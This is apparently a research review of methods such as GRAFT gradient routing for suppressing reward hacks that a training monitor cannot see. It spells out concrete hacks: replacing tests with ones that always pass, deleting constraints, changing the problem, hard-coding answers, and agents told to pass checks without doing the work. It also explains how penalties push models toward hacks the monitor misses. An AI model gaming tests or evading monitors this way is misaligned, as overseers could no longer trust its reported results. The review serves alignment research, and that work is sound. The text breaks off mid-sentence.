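Tice and colleagues avoided that limitation by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on ordinary text, text without the material about AI, or ordinary text plus about 1% added documents on well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The added documents covered situations like those in the "article" questions. They wrote no documents for the "textbook" questions, which they held out.

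| Pretraining text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text was only slightly better than chance. The questions were multiple choice, and Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, but the documents on well-behaved AI had a large effect, and much of it survived later training. When both models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

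Those documents often described an AI that considers a bad action and rejects it for a stated reason. In effect, they contained labels written as prose. They worked much better than removing the subject, so what a model learns about a misbehavior from a text can matter more than whether the text mentions it.

The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence of generalization to new questions about familiar kinds of misbehavior than of generalization to a new kind, because both sets of questions cover subjects such as deception and the pursuit of power.

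### Knowing about C is different from having a label for it

There is a good case for not treating prior exposure as a leak, because a model can know what cheating is and still cheat. The model that Wong and colleagues trained had almost certainly read about tampering with tests during pretraining. When it was trained without a monitor, nothing taught it to avoid tampering on this task, and it learned to overwrite the tests.

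A held-out test can also compare two runs that start from the same pretrained model, with the developer labeling A in only one of them. Both models have read the same text about C, so if C declines only in the run with labels on A, prior exposure cannot be the whole explanation.

Exposure could still explain why labels on A had any effect on C. If the model learned before the experiment that overwriting tests and swapping inputs are both cheating, a penalty on A may discourage cheating in general. The decline in C is real, but it would then depend on that earlier learning.

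Some evidence suggests that exposure makes later labels more effective. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. They then gave the models the same training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model pretrained only on clean text scored 38.86 after this training. The model pretrained with 10% 4chan text scored 27.45, although it had been more toxic beforehand. The benefit was much smaller with ordinary fine-tuning, after which the models scored 39.27 and 37.62.

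The earlier study *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) suggests a possible reason. Filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made a model less likely to produce toxic text but worse at recognizing it. A model that recognizes a behavior well may learn more from being told to avoid it.

Unlabeled examples can have a similar effect. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues first trained the strong model on pairs of chatbot answers without showing it which answer people preferred. Training on the weak supervisor's labels then recovered about 10–20% more of the gap. Neither this experiment nor the one with 4chan text tested whether training on labels for one kind of misbehavior reduces another, so they support only part of the argument.

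*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) provides evidence that the meaning a model attaches to one behavior can affect its other behaviors. In its experiment, a model that learned to reward hack also became misaligned more broadly. Adding one line to the model's instructions to present hacking as acceptable cut the final misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. The researchers hypothesize that pretraining had taught the model to associate reward hacking with other bad behavior. If so, a penalty on A could also discourage C through the same association, though the experiment did not test that.

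A result from Tice and colleagues complicates this explanation. They fine-tuned their models on narrowly harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, and every model became broadly misaligned, including the one whose training data had been filtered to remove almost all text about AI. Bad behavior can therefore spread without text about AI. However, the filter left in text about harmful people, and the model could have learned the association from that.

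### Which claims a developer can test

The developer can count the flags and training examples that mark C as bad to check whether C received any labels during this training.

The claim that C never received labels is harder to support. Released models have usually been fine-tuned after pretraining, often on safety examples or a teacher model's answers. Tice and colleagues used 150,000 safety examples in one stage of fine-tuning. Only someone with access to all of that data could check it for C. The developer's own training can also expose the model to C before the experiment begins. In *Countdown-Code*, some types of hack were present before reinforcement learning started.

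Developers usually can't show that a pretrained language model never encountered C. Xian and colleagues could check 1,000 class names, but a developer would have to search hundreds of billions of tokens for a behavior that can be described in countless ways. This is the problem of "typing" and "using computer" on a much larger scale. Tice and colleagues filtered the pretraining text and used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours to train each new model, but their filter looks for text about AI and other nonhuman minds, so it would miss most stories about students who cheat.

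The experiment supports a narrower claim. Training on labels for A reduced C in a model that received no labels for C during that training but may already have had a concept of C. This is useful evidence about misbehavior that people have often written about, because deployed models will have been trained on similar text. It is weaker evidence about a failure nobody has described, since the model may have no concept that connects that failure to A.

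## When a method suppresses hacks its monitor cannot see, what has it shown?

If hack C is rare after a developer trains a model with labels on hack A, the labels on A may not be the reason. C may have received labels by accident, or it may have been unlikely to spread anyway. Ward and colleagues offer the most direct test so far. They wrote monitors with exact rules that could never flag some hacks, then trained models with GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). The trained models rarely hacked, even in the ways the monitors miss.

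### How gradient routing works

A neural network learns from gradients, which specify how to adjust each parameter after each example. Normally, any example can adjust any parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some gradients so that chosen examples adjust only chosen parameters.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests or trees. They added neurons to the model, sent the updates from selected words in those stories to the new neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, this method removed more of what the model had learned from them than leaving the labeled stories out of training did. But the unlabeled stories were of the same kind as the labeled ones, so the result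 is evidence that the method works with few labels, not that it works without any.

The same is true of their reinforcement learning experiment, in which an agent on a small grid should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. Only some games had labels showing which of the two the agent had reached, and the labels covered both diamonds and ghosts. With labels in 5% of games, gradient routing did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels.

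Two other results come closer to testing a held-out class. Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida" became associated with that position too. In a larger model, they routed 20 words related to virology, deleted the parameters that had received the updates, and briefly retrained the model on two virology passages. The model's prediction error on virology text was still 0.171 higher than before, even with the 20 words left out of the calculation, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. The labels in these experiments covered single words, so a word did not receive a label just because it appeared next to "virus". This is an important difference from GRAFT, whose labels cover whole responses.

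### GRAFT step by step

GRAFT applies gradient routing to a model that has already gone through pretraining:

1. The developer freezes the model's parameters and adds two equally small sets of new ones to every layer, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they add about 0.7% to the total.
2. With both adapters switched on, the model writes responses to the target task, and the training program scores them with the usual reward.
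3. A response without a flag updates both adapters. A flagged response updates only the forget adapter, and the training program doubles that update.
4. Alongside this, the model practices with only the retain adapter switched on. These are the anchor updates. Ideally they use a separate task that has no loopholes.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The doubling keeps the monitor from acting as a weak penalty. A response normally updates both adapters, so blocking one without the doubling would halve what the model learns from a flagged hack and give unflagged hacks an advantage. The anchor updates train the model to work with the retain adapter alone, because it will eventually have to and nothing else in the procedure trains it to do so.

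Under GRAFT, the monitor never changes the reward on the target task. Hacks it catches and hacks it misses both keep their full reward, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. With a reward penalty, a model would instead get more reward by switching from a hack the monitor catches to one it misses.

The table shows the result of applying GRAFT to the group of four responses from the coding example. GRAFT leaves flagged responses out of the group's average. The numbers are advantages before GRPO divides them by the spread of scores, and the forget adapter's column includes the doubling.

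| Response | Reward | Retain adapter, flag on A | Forget adapter, flag on A | Retain adapter, flags on A and C | Forget adapter, flags on A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, correct | 1 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Honest, wrong | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Hack A | 1 | none | +0.67 | none | +1.00 |
| Hack C | 1 | +0.33 | +0.33 | none | +1.00 |

If the monitor misses C, training pushes the retain adapter toward C as strongly as toward the honest solution, so the routing rule alone does not stop the deployed model from learning C. If C is still rare after training, either the model seldom wrote it during training or something weakened its effect on the retain adapter.

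### Three hacks and a monitor that catches one

Ward and colleagues ran their main experiment in *Countdown-Code*. The model receives a list of numbers and a target, such as 44, 19, 35 and 98, and has to reach the target with arithmetic that uses each number once. It gets a solution file and a test file and returns edited versions of both. It earns the reward if its solution passes its own test, which allows three kinds of hack:

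- Trivial test: replace the test with one that always passes.
- Constraint removal: delete the rule that each number must appear exactly once.
- Problem substitution: change the numbers or the target, then solve the easier puzzle.

The trivial test corresponds to A in the running example, and problem substitution corresponds to C. The monitor flags every trivial test and nothing else, so its flag rate on the other two kinds is zero.

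Before reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model, Qwen3-8B, on 15,599 solutions that *Countdown-Code* had collected from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of them were hacks. In *Countdown-Code*'s experiments, Qwen3-8B did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was fine-tuned on these solutions first, it came to hack in most of its responses.

| Model | Share of responses that hack | Main kind of hack |
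|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning only | 4.7% | Trivial test 2.0%, constraint removal 1.6%, problem substitution 0.8%, other 0.4% |
| No monitor | More than half | Trivial test |
| Reward penalty | About 28% | Constraint removal, about 26% |
| GRAFT without routing | About 22% | Not broken down |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | Up to 38% | Trivial test |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% | Not broken down |

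GRAFT without routing ignores the monitor, updates both adapters on every response and still deletes one of them at the end. It left far more hacking than GRAFT did, so deleting half of the new parameters is not enough without the monitor's flags. On a version of the puzzle without loopholes, GRAFT's finished model solved roughly 16 percentage points more problems than before, so GRAFT did not reduce hacking by making the model worse at the task.

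### The unflagged hacks never spread

The monitor never mistakenly flagged constraint removal or problem substitution, and both were rare in the finished model. Ward and colleagues report that neither emerged during training, even with the forget adapter switched on, so deleting the adapter could not have removed them. Their rarity therefore does not show that suppression transferred from a labeled class to two unlabeled ones.

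One kind of hack can also take over while another stays close to zero when no monitor supplies labels. *Countdown-Code* breaks down the hacks of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, after it was fine-tuned on the same solutions and trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model hacked in 96.3% of its responses when it always chose the most likely next word. Every hack edited the test file, almost always to make the test pass automatically, and none changed the numbers or the target. In a smaller model that skipped the fine-tuning, every hack changed the target and none edited the test file.

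The comparison with the reward penalty supports a different conclusion, that GRAFT avoided a problem the penalty caused. Constraint removal rose from 1.6% to about 26% under the penalty and did not rise under GRAFT. That result is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that labels on trivial tests taught the model anything about constraint removal.

A low starting rate probably does not explain the absence of the other hacks. Prime Intellect's research post *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a 1-billion-parameter model with a hidden bonus for using a particular word in a story. "Midnight" started in 1.56% of stories and reached half of them after 18 training steps. "Tuesday" started in 0.16% and reached 47.7% by step 100. Ward and colleagues trained for 200 steps, with constraint removal starting at 1.6% and problem substitution at 0.8%. Their penalty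 runs also show directly that constraint removal can spread from its starting rate when trivial tests no longer earn reward.

One sign that unflagged hacks declined is that they made up about 2.8% of responses after fine-tuning, while all hacks together made up 1.6% after GRAFT. But the model's solve rate also rose from 60% to between 76% and 79%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and a model has less reason to hack a puzzle it can solve. If the model used unflagged hacks as often as before on the puzzles it could not solve, their rate would have fallen to between 1.5% and 1.7% without any transfer.

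A variant of the experiment also weakens the case that low hack rates depend on routing. When only half of the prompts allowed hacks, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT, even though it uses no monitor during training. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that encourages or permits hacking during training and removes it afterward.

### Better evidence from another task

Ward and colleagues also tested the finished models on LeetCode programming problems in the same two-file format. On these problems a model can hard-code the expected answers, which is hack B in the running example. Hard-coding is impossible in the number puzzle because each puzzle has only one case to solve, so the monitor could not have labeled it during training, either by mistake or alongside another hack.

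| Model | Hard-coding on LeetCode |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.8% |
| No monitor | 31.2% |
| Reward penalty | 28.8% |
| GRAFT without routing | 19.1% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 30.8% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 7.6% |

Learning to hack the puzzle made models more likely to hard-code answers elsewhere. With GRAFT, removing the forget adapter eliminated most of that increase. The anchor updates also used LeetCode problems, so honest practice may have helped, but GRAFT without routing still hard-coded answers 19.1% of the time. Labels on trivial tests therefore reduced a kind of hack that received no labels during the experiment.

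GRAFT kept the puzzle training from spreading hacking to a new task, but the finished model still hard-coded about as often as it had at the start. The spread was also narrow. Ward and colleagues tried five other prompt formats, and in four of them the model with both adapters hacked about as often as the model before reinforcement learning, so GRAFT had almost nothing to remove.

### When two hacks share a response

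Ward and colleagues ran a second set of tests on SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, in six toy environments. In each environment, half of the prompts allow a hack, and the monitor catches only some forms of it.

| Environment | Task | Hack | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| addition | Add two numbers | Insert "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Any response with "indeed" | Responses with only the other three words |
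| cities_qa | Say which country a city is in | Same words | Any response with "indeed" | Responses with only the other three words |
| object_qa | Answer questions about objects | Same words | Any response with "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Responses with only "indeed" |
| persona_qa | Answer questions from a boss or a student | Insert flattering words | Any response with "beautiful" | Responses with only the other five words |
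| repeat_extra | Repeat a phrase once | Repeat it several times | Repeats in a row | Repeats with other words between them |
| sort | Sort a list of numbers | Copy the list unsorted | An exact copy | A copy with commas or other marks between the numbers |

GRAFT hacked less than the other methods, and the finished models used few hacks of either form. In the four environments with word lists, however, the monitor can supervise a word it is supposed to miss. In object_qa, for example, the monitor misses "indeed", but it flags a response that calls a banana "actually, indeed yellow" because of "actually". Training then routes the whole response to the forget adapter, so the forget adapter learns "indeed" as well as "actually", and the retain adapter learns neither.

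Under the published rule, a response that contains both "indeed" and "actually" counts as detectable. The monitor therefore flags no undetectable responses, by definition, but it may flag many of the responses that contain "indeed". Suppose 1,000 responses contain "indeed" and 800 of them also contain "actually". The monitor flags those 800, or 80% of the responses that contain "indeed", and none of the 200 undetectable ones. A test of whether the model stops saying "indeed" would not test an unlabeled behavior.

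The rewards encourage this kind of mixing. Each different intensifier earns 0.1 points, up to 0.3, so a model needs three different words to earn the full bonus. In object_qa, the monitor flags at least two of any three the model can choose. In addition and cities_qa, three of the four possible sets of three include the flagged word, "indeed". In persona_qa, half of the possible sets include "beautiful".

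This leak is inferred from the published rules. Ward and colleagues do not report how often flagged and unflagged words appeared together. They say that training without a monitor in object_qa led to frequent use of both "indeed" and "actually", but they do not say whether the two appeared in the same responses.

Their starting rates do limit the possible overlap in object_qa. Before training, 8.0% of responses contained at least one of the four words, and 6.4% contained "indeed" but none of the other three. At most 1.6% could have contained both "indeed" and a flagged word, so the monitor would have flagged no more than 20% of the responses with "indeed". That share could have grown during training as the model learned that combining them earns reward. Each of the small training runs took 1 to 2.5 hours on one GPU, so counting the overlaps in a new run would take little compute.

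The rules for repeat_extra and sort make the flagged and unflagged forms mutually exclusive. A copied list either has commas between its numbers or it doesn't, so a flag on the exact copy cannot also cover the version with commas. These two environments are the better tests of transfer, but they have limits too. The model has to keep producing the unflagged form during training, or its absence is as uninformative as it was in the number puzzle. Ward and colleagues found that it did so in some of the six environments. The two forms are also nearly the same behavior, so generalizing from a copied list to one with commas is a much smaller step than generalizing from rewriting a test to changing the problem.

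### Anchor updates carry labels too

In the number puzzle, the anchor updates used programming problems that the model could not hack. Ward and colleagues had trouble finding a suitable second task for the tiny model, so in the six environments they used the target task itself. The model answered with only the retain adapter switched on, and the training program subtracted 2 points from any flagged response. These updates used 128 of the 640 responses in each training step.

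The monitor still never changed the reward for responses the model wrote with both adapters on. But for a fifth of the data, GRAFT applied an ordinary reward penalty directly to the parameters the developer keeps. If a penalized response contained both "actually" and "indeed", the penalty discouraged both words.

The penalty is probably not the main reason for the low hack rates. When Ward and colleagues removed the anchor updates, the average hack rates across the six environments stayed about as low. However, task performance fell to almost nothing in two environments and below the original model's in a third, so these models are not an ideal comparison. They also tried anchor updates on prompts that did not allow hacks, where there is little hacking to penalize. The finished models did not hack, even with 16 ordinary responses for every anchor response. A reward penalty failed to eliminate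 hacking in five of the six environments, even when half of the training data came from those safe prompts.

Neither change removes the leak through shared responses, because the flags that route updates still cover every word in a response.

### Fewer flags and different flags

When Ward and colleagues made the monitor skip detectable hacks at random, GRAFT produced less hacking than the reward penalty at every level they tried, although it often did worse on the task.

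One flag in ten was often enough, so a flagged word that appears in a tenth of the responses with "indeed" might be enough too. The 20% limit at the start of object_qa does not rule that out.

In the addition task, the monitor normally flags "indeed" and misses the other three words. The result was very different when Ward and colleagues made it flag those three words and miss "indeed". The model trained with GRAFT then hacked about 60% of the time.

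The starting rates suggest why. Before training, 14.7% of responses contained one of the words, but only 2.8% contained one without also containing "indeed". The original monitor would have flagged about 81% of the hacks at that stage. The swapped monitor would have missed every hack in which "indeed" was the only added word, and these may have been most of the hacks. Ward and colleagues made the same swap in cities_qa and persona_qa, where hacking still fell to about zero. They attribute the difference to the share of hacks that remained detectable.

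At the start, at least 19% of the hacks contained no "indeed", so the swapped monitor could still flag them. When the monitor skipped hacks at random, flagging 10% was often enough. The comparison is rough because the shares change during training and results vary by task. But a patterned gap can leave a common form of hack with no labels at all, which random gaps don't do.

### Choosing settings without seeing the hidden hacks

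Ward and colleagues also guarded against leaking labels through their choice of settings. They chose the learning rates for the number puzzle using only the reward and the rate of flagged hacks, both of which a developer could see. They chose the size of the baseline's penalty for the six environments in the same way.

They also showed which model such a developer would end up with by scoring each one on its reward minus twice its rate of visible hacks. Apart from GRAFT, the highest-scoring model was one trained with the reward penalty. It appeared free of hacks but hacked on 28% of its responses.

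The design of the six environments did depend on the hidden hacks. Ward and colleagues adjusted the rules until training without a monitor produced many detectable hacks and a reward penalty failed to stop the undetectable ones. This gave GRAFT no labels, because they did not choose the split between the two forms by how well GRAFT performed. But it favored GRAFT by ensuring that there were plenty of hacks to flag and that the rival method, the reward penalty, would struggle. The swapped addition task shows how much worse GRAFT can do when the monitor misses the most common form of hack. Ward and colleagues did not measure how often conditions this favorable occur in practice.

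### Three explanations for the missing hacks

Ward and colleagues suggest three ways GRAFT could keep unflagged hacks out of the finished model, with different implications for generalization.

**Pre-empted exploration.** A model that already earns full reward with A has little to gain from C. Suppose honest attempts succeed 60% of the time and the model never hacks. A response that uses C would then earn 0.4 points more than the average response. If half of the responses use A, the average rises to 0.8 and C's advantage falls to 0.2. If all of them use A, C has no advantage and training stops making it more common.

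This fits the number puzzle and also *Countdown-Code*'s models, in which one kind of hack crowded out the rest without any routing. Prime Intellect found that competition from the visible task can also delay a hack. Its model took 77 steps to use a hidden bonus word in half of its responses when it could steadily improve at the visible task, and 38 when that task was too hard to improve at.

Pre-emption can also displace honest work. In one version of the sort environment, the model could not easily tell which prompts allowed the hack, so it tried the hack on all of them. GRAFT then had no honest answers to train on, and the model never learned to sort.

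If pre-emption is the cause, C is rare because A was available and highly rewarded, not because anyone labeled A. Pre-emption is a weaker explanation in the environments with word lists, where adding a second or third word gets more reward than using one. It also cannot explain the environments where the model kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training.

**Inoculation.** Training changes a model less when the model already assigns a response high probability. If the forget adapter has learned from A to make hacks in general more likely, it also makes C responses more likely, so the retain adapter changes less. The LeetCode results make this plausible, because the forget adapter increased a kind of hack that never appeared in the puzzle. But when Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model on agent transcripts, GRAFT did better than a method that trains the forget adapter first and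 then freezes it, so a fixed inoculation is probably not the whole explanation.

The **absorption** hypothesis, from Cloud and colleagues, is that labeled examples of A build features in the forget adapter that are useful for hacking in general. When the model later writes an unflagged C response, those features would already be active, so the update would strengthen them and build little in the retain adapter. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with children's stories, a rival method let only one of its separate modules process each story. The features in the forest module were unavailable for unlabeled forest stories, and the method failed unless every forest story had a label.

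*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports more direct evidence of absorption in a bilingual model. Unlabeled examples of the language the researchers wanted to remove mostly changed the parameters reserved for that language. Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their toy environments but did not find a strong separation, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

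Inoculation and absorption would both count as generalization, since what the model learned from labeled hacks would change how it learns from unlabeled ones. Both also require A and C to share something the forget adapter can learn. In the environments with word lists, though, a leak through shared responses would produce much the same result, because the forget adapter would learn "indeed" and the word would disappear when the developer deleted the adapter. Giving the bonus only when a response contains exactly one of the words would remove the reward for mixing them. If the model then kept using "indeed" during training and GRAFT still kept it out of the finished model, shared flags would be a much less likely explanation.

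## Can teacher-written training data mark the held-out class?

A method can also pick out C by a feature other than the hack. Developers sometimes add text from a teacher model to training, for example because the model being trained would take a long time to discover a hack by itself. If the teacher writes all the hacks and the model writes all the honest solutions, knowing who wrote a response is enough to know whether it is a hack. A method that only tells the two writers apart will appear to recognize hacks.

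Suppose the hypothetical developer adds teacher-written examples of A and C to training and labels only A. A detector of cheating and a detector of the teacher's writing style would both fit those labels perfectly.

| Response | Written by | Detector of cheating | Detector of the teacher's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack A | Teacher | Flag | Flag |
| Honest solution | Model | No flag | No flag |
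| Hack C | Teacher | Flag, if it generalizes | Flag |
| Hack C | Model | Flag, if it generalizes | No flag |
| Honest solution | Teacher | No flag | Flag |

The style detector flags all of the teacher's C responses and none of the model's honest ones, which is the largest possible leak. The developer would see C decline and conclude that the labels on A had generalized. The developer could catch the mistake from the bottom two rows, but this training data contains no honest solutions by the teacher, and no C responses by the model unless the model starts to hack.

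Adding some honest solutions from the teacher helps only a little. Suppose a batch has four hacks by the teacher and 28 honest responses by the model. If four of the model's responses are replaced with honest ones by the teacher, the style detector still flags every hack and now flags four of the 28 honest responses, so the difference between the two flag rates falls only from 100 to 86 percentage points. A response's source stops predicting whether it is a hack only when hacks make up the same share of the teacher's responses as of the model's, which can't happen while the teacher hacks and the model does not. It is simpler to compare flag rates within the teacher's responses, where the style detector flags every hack and every honest solution, so the difference is zero.

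### Vampires, werewolves and reward hacks

Ward and colleagues mention a blog post about gradient routing without labels, written at about the same time as their paper. Its author made this mistake and then found a way to avoid it.

The author wanted to replace the monitor with a direction in the model's internal numbers. To find one, the author took about 20 programming problems, each with a cheating solution and a clean one, and ran them through the model:

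hack direction = average of (activations on the cheating solution − activations on the clean solution)

During training, a response that lines up with this direction counts as a likely hack, and its updates go to an adapter that the author later deletes.

The author used the task from Wong and colleagues' experiments, in which a small model learns to overwrite the function that grades its code. A run would have taken more than 40 hours on a single GPU, but the author cut this to five, partly by adding hacks written by a teacher. For the first 30 steps, each batch of about 32 responses included about four of these hacks, for a total of roughly 120. The model wrote all the other responses, so none of the honest solutions came from the teacher.

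For comparison, the author also tried a direction that contrasts vampires with werewolves, and a random one.

| Direction used for routing | Hack rate after deleting the adapter |
|---|---|
| Hacks versus solutions | 0 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0 |
| Random | 0.094 |
| No routing | 0.323 |

The difference between vampires and werewolves is unrelated to cheating at programming, so something else must have made the hacks easy to separate. The author concluded that routing had separated the teacher's responses from the model's own. If the vampire direction had not been tested, the top row would have seemed to show a method that eliminates hacking with almost no labels.

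Each evaluation used only 32 prompts, so a rate of 0.094 is three hacks. If the vampire direction and the random one worked equally well, chance would produce a gap of that size about a quarter of the time. Zero hacks in 32 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. But the difference between zero and the roughly ten hacks in 32 without routing is too large to be sampling error. The random direction is also an imperfect control, because it lay outside the space in which the adapter operates, while the other two directions lay inside it.

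### The same idea without the teacher's hacks

The author then trained a model without the teacher's hacks and saved the first version that had both solved a problem and hacked one. The author tested how well different directions could identify hacks among the model's own responses, using a score that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall:

score = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

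A perfect detector scores 1. The formula gives more weight to precision than to recall.

| Where the author measured the direction | Hand-written pairs | Pairs the model wrote | Vampires versus werewolves | Fitted to the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main activations | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Gradients | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Inside the adapter | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

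None of the directions built without the true labels reached 0.5. When the author measured them on gradients, the vampire direction did better than the hand-written pairs. Even a direction fitted to the true labels scored at most 0.69, so a single direction may be too simple to detect these hacks. Full training runs confirmed the negative result.

Finally, the author stopped routing and used the hack direction only to set an adapter's starting values. One half of the adapter started pointing toward hacks and the other half away from them. After training, the model hacked in 52.9% of its responses. Removing the half that had started pointing toward hacks cut this by 63%, to 19.5%.

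A control makes this result less impressive. When the author swapped the two halves, the final model hacked 22% of the time, which differs from this result by less than one response in 32. The author sees some effect of the direction in this comparison. But removing half of any adapter may undo some of what the model learned, which could explain much of the drop in hacking.

### Hacks written under a special prompt

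A prompt, rather than a model, can reveal a hack. Ward and colleagues ran this risk in their largest experiment, when they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on agent transcripts from *Terminal Wrench*.

In the training data, every clean transcript came from an agent that received only the task, while every hack came from an agent that also received a prompt describing it as an authorized tester and telling it to pass the checks without doing the intended work. Ward and colleagues removed this prompt from the transcripts before training, but they could not remove its influence on what the agents wrote, for example if an agent commented on weaknesses in the checks.

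The agent's identity is a much weaker clue to whether a transcript contains a hack, because the same three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) wrote both kinds of transcript in similar proportions. Gemini, for instance, wrote 41% of the hacks in the full dataset and 42% of the clean transcripts.

The dataset also contains the transcripts needed to check for a leak. In 1,216 of them, an agent received the hacking prompt but solved the task honestly. Ward and colleagues left these out. If all of them were added, a method could learn to treat Claude's style as a sign of honesty, because Claude wrote 1,027 and Gemini only 38. A researcher could avoid this by using only Claude's transcripts, since Claude produced nearly equal numbers of hacks (1,119) and honest solutions (1,027) under the hacking prompt.

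Ward and colleagues labeled a random 20% of the hacks, which made up 10% of all the data because half of the training transcripts contained hacks. They then trained models with GRAFT and several other methods and tested them on 99 new tasks, with and without the hacking prompt.

| Model | Approximate hack rate with the hacking prompt |
|---|---|
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 30% |
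| Trained only on clean transcripts | 30% |
| GRAFT without routing | 80% |

GRAFT solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained only on clean transcripts. Zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true hack rate of up to about 3%.

Without the hacking prompt, the methods were hard to tell apart, and all but two hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. GRAFT without routing was one of the methods below 5%, and it solved more tasks than GRAFT. Ward and colleagues trained each model only once.

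GRAFT's advantage was therefore clear only when the test used the same prompt that had produced the hacks in the training data. GRAFT may have removed either a tendency to cheat or a tendency to behave the way agents do under that prompt. Ward and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the model always attempted an honest solution, but we would expect that under either explanation. A source leak also remains possible, because the experiment does not test for one. An easy check would be to use very different words to ask the finished model to cheat.

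In the table, GRAFT's hack rate is below that of the original model. Deleting the forget adapter cannot by itself cause this, so the retain adapter must have learned something that opposes hacking. The forget adapter may push the model toward hack-like text on every transcript, so that the retain adapter has to cancel that push on the clean ones. If so, the retain adapter could have learned to cancel the style that the hacking prompt produces, the cheating, or both.

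Even without a source leak, this experiment could not test a held-out class, because the transcripts to label were chosen at random. *Terminal Wrench* sorts its hacks into 11 overlapping categories. A random 20% of the full dataset would include about 449 of the 2,243 hacks in the largest category (solutions with no real logic) and about eight of the 38 in the smallest. Unlike in the number puzzle, a lack of unflagged hacks cannot explain the result, because the transcripts were fixed in advance and 44% of the unlabeled ones contained hacks.

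A researcher could use the categories to build a proper test, for example by leaving every case of "binary hijacking" (replacing or patching system programs) unlabeled. This would take some care, because the average hack belongs to about 1.8 categories and a label covers the whole transcript.

### Honest answers that taught a model to hack

The training data in all of these experiments contained hacks. A developer who wants to keep C out of the data might delete every example of it from the teacher's answers. In 2025, researchers tested whether data without any hacks could still teach a model to hack.

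They used simple programming problems that came with a few tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. To pass every test, a program had to treat that one input as a special case, which is a form of hard-coding (hack B in the running example). The researchers created the training data in three steps:

1. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this required special cases. With this prompt, it hacked 28% of the time.
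2. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with an LLM judge and by hand. This left 146 answers, each with the model's reasoning.
3. They deleted the prompt that encouraged hacking and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the answers.

After fine-tuning, the model hacked significantly more on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers instead left the prompt in the training data, hacking fell. Honest answers could therefore raise or lower hacking, depending on whether the training data still included the prompt that had produced them.

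Readers questioned whether the data was free of hacks, because an LLM judge makes mistakes. The researchers replied that they had read many of the answers and removed two or three hacks the judge missed. They had also seen the effect in an earlier multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because the model picked either an honest program or a special-cased one. This makes missed hacks an unlikely explanation, though a few could still have contributed. Two hacks among 146 answers would be 1.4%, a slightly larger share than in the fine-tuning data that primed models to hack the number puzzle.

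The reasoning is a more likely cause. The model mentioned the tests in its reasoning in half of the answers, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In some answers, it considered adding a special case and then wrote honest code. The researchers looked at ten random answers and found two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. They had checked only whether the final code was honest, so training also reinforced the thoughts about hacking that came before it.

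To see whether the effect was specific to GPT-4o-mini, the researchers trained other models on its answers. GPT-4o then hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high hack rates, hacked less. But every model hacked more when trained without the encouraging prompt than when trained with it. At least part of the effect therefore came from something other models could also learn from. The researchers did not train on the code alone, which would have shown how much the reasoning mattered.

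They also reported that training on the honest answers caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. One reader objected that the ordinary training had kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, so the model might have learned to hack only when asked. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the effect of the honest answers.

A developer who removes C by filtering has to filter the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers. If the teacher considers swapping the inputs and decides against it, its reasoning still describes C and passes judgment on it, so C is not absent from the training data. A student trained on that text might commit C more often, as in this experiment, or less often, as with the documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining.

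### Number lists that carry a preference

Removing all visible traces of C may still not be enough. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs even though the outputs seem to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud, the first author of the original paper on gradient routing, reported the effect with other researchers in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

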